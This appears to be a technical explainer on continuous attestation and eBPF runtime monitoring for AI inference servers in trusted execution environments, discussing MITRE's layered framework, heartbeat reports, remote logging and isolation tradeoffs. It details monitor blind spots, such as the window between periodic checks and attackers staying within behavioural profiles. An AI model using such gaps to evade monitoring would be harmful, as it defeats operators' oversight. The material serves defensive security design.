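Attestation means giving another party evidence that a machine is in a trustworthy state. Most systems do this once, when the machine starts, and so miss anything that happens later. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, add that evidence about only a few components can mislead the party that relies on it. Some of the same researchers worked on MITRE's framework, which repeats the checks while the machine runs and divides them into three layers:

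| Layer | Main evidence | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | A report signed by the hardware, covering firmware and the boot process | Pass, fail |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of the operating system, containers and model files | Pass, fail |
| Runtime | The kernel's system-call table and modules; programs started, connections made and the pattern of system calls | Pass, alert, fail |

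The framework is for trusted execution environments, in which the processor protects a workload's memory from the host's operating system and the cloud provider. Inside the environment, one component gathers evidence and another compares it with the expected values. A third sends the signed result to the organisation that relies on the service. That organisation can then withdraw the server's access to encryption keys. The raw evidence stays inside the environment for privacy and because a kernel check may cover gigabytes of memory.

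For an inference process, the runtime layer includes an eBPF profile of expected system calls and connections. If the component checks the profile every 60 seconds, the recommended default, and an attacker starts a shell 5 seconds after a check, the attacker has 55 seconds before the next check fails. That is enough time to send out a private key or the few megabytes of memory in the Ollama leak. The framework also calls for eBPF programs that block unlisted connections immediately, which would do more to prevent the theft.

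Periodic reports are more useful against an attacker who silences the monitor. Each result carries a signature and a number that increases with every report, so nobody can present an old "pass" as new. If reports stop for twice the normal interval (120 seconds by default), the organisation treats the machine as untrusted. A network fault can also stop the reports, so this protection can interrupt a healthy service.

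The framework also guards against a customer's own administrator. The platform vendor sets the expected values for the kernel and the monitoring software, and the customer cannot override them. Someone who steals the administrator's account therefore cannot approve an altered monitor, but everyone has to trust the vendor.

Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the behavioural profile will not trigger the monitor. Basic kernel checks can also miss some added hooks, so they recommend comparing the active hooks with an expected list, or disclosing that the system does not do this. Fuhriman says the framework formalises the problem of altered eBPF programs, but its list of kernel evidence does not specifically name those programs. Only deeper checks of kernel memory would be likely to cover them.

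The framework's GPU checks produce a separate report for each GPU, covering its identity, firmware and protected mode. They do not show what the GPU computes, and Spina and colleagues note that vendors have not yet standardised data on GPU behaviour. MITRE leaves testing the design against a working implementation to future work, so there is no detection or false-alarm rate to compare with those of RE-MOAT or Argus.

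### What each protection assumes

| Protection | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loading rights | Fewer processes can load eBPF programs or alter the monitor | The attacker has not already gained those rights, and cannot get them through a kernel flaw |
| Logs on another machine | Records survive if the attacker later takes over the server | The records were true when sent, and the attacker cannot also reach the log server |
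| Integrity checks | Changes to the kernel or monitor become visible | The original state was sound, the checker is out of the attacker's reach, and the hardware and signing keys are secure |
| Stronger isolation | A compromised model server is further from the host's kernel and monitor | The isolation layer has no exploitable flaw |

A remote log preserves more evidence the sooner records leave the server. If the monitor sends them every second, an attacker who gains root can falsify later records but will usually be too late to remove the record of the break-in. If it sends them every five minutes, the attacker may delete that record before it is sent. Tetragon's developers recommend encrypting the connection, since someone who intercepts the records could learn what the monitor covers. MITRE's framework also writes results to an append-only public log. If the reporting component gives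 the organisation false results, they will differ from those in the public log, but someone has to compare the two to notice.

Stronger isolation often makes monitoring harder. A model server in its own virtual machine has a separate kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. But a monitor on the host sees mainly the virtual machine's network and disk traffic, not the programs that start inside it. Running the monitor inside the virtual machine makes those programs visible, but the attacker may then be able to disable the monitor.

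Enclaves such as Intel SGX hide even more. Kariuki and colleagues extended Linux so that eBPF programs can read an enclave's memory through a driver for each type of environment, and demonstrated this with SGX. The operator can then see inside the enclave, but has to trust the driver with the data the enclave was meant to protect.

Some processors support several privilege levels within one protected virtual machine. On these, MITRE's framework allows the component that evaluates the evidence to run at the highest level, with the model server and its operating system below it. An attacker who takes over that operating system could still send false evidence to the evaluator, but could not change the evaluator itself without breaking the processor's protection.
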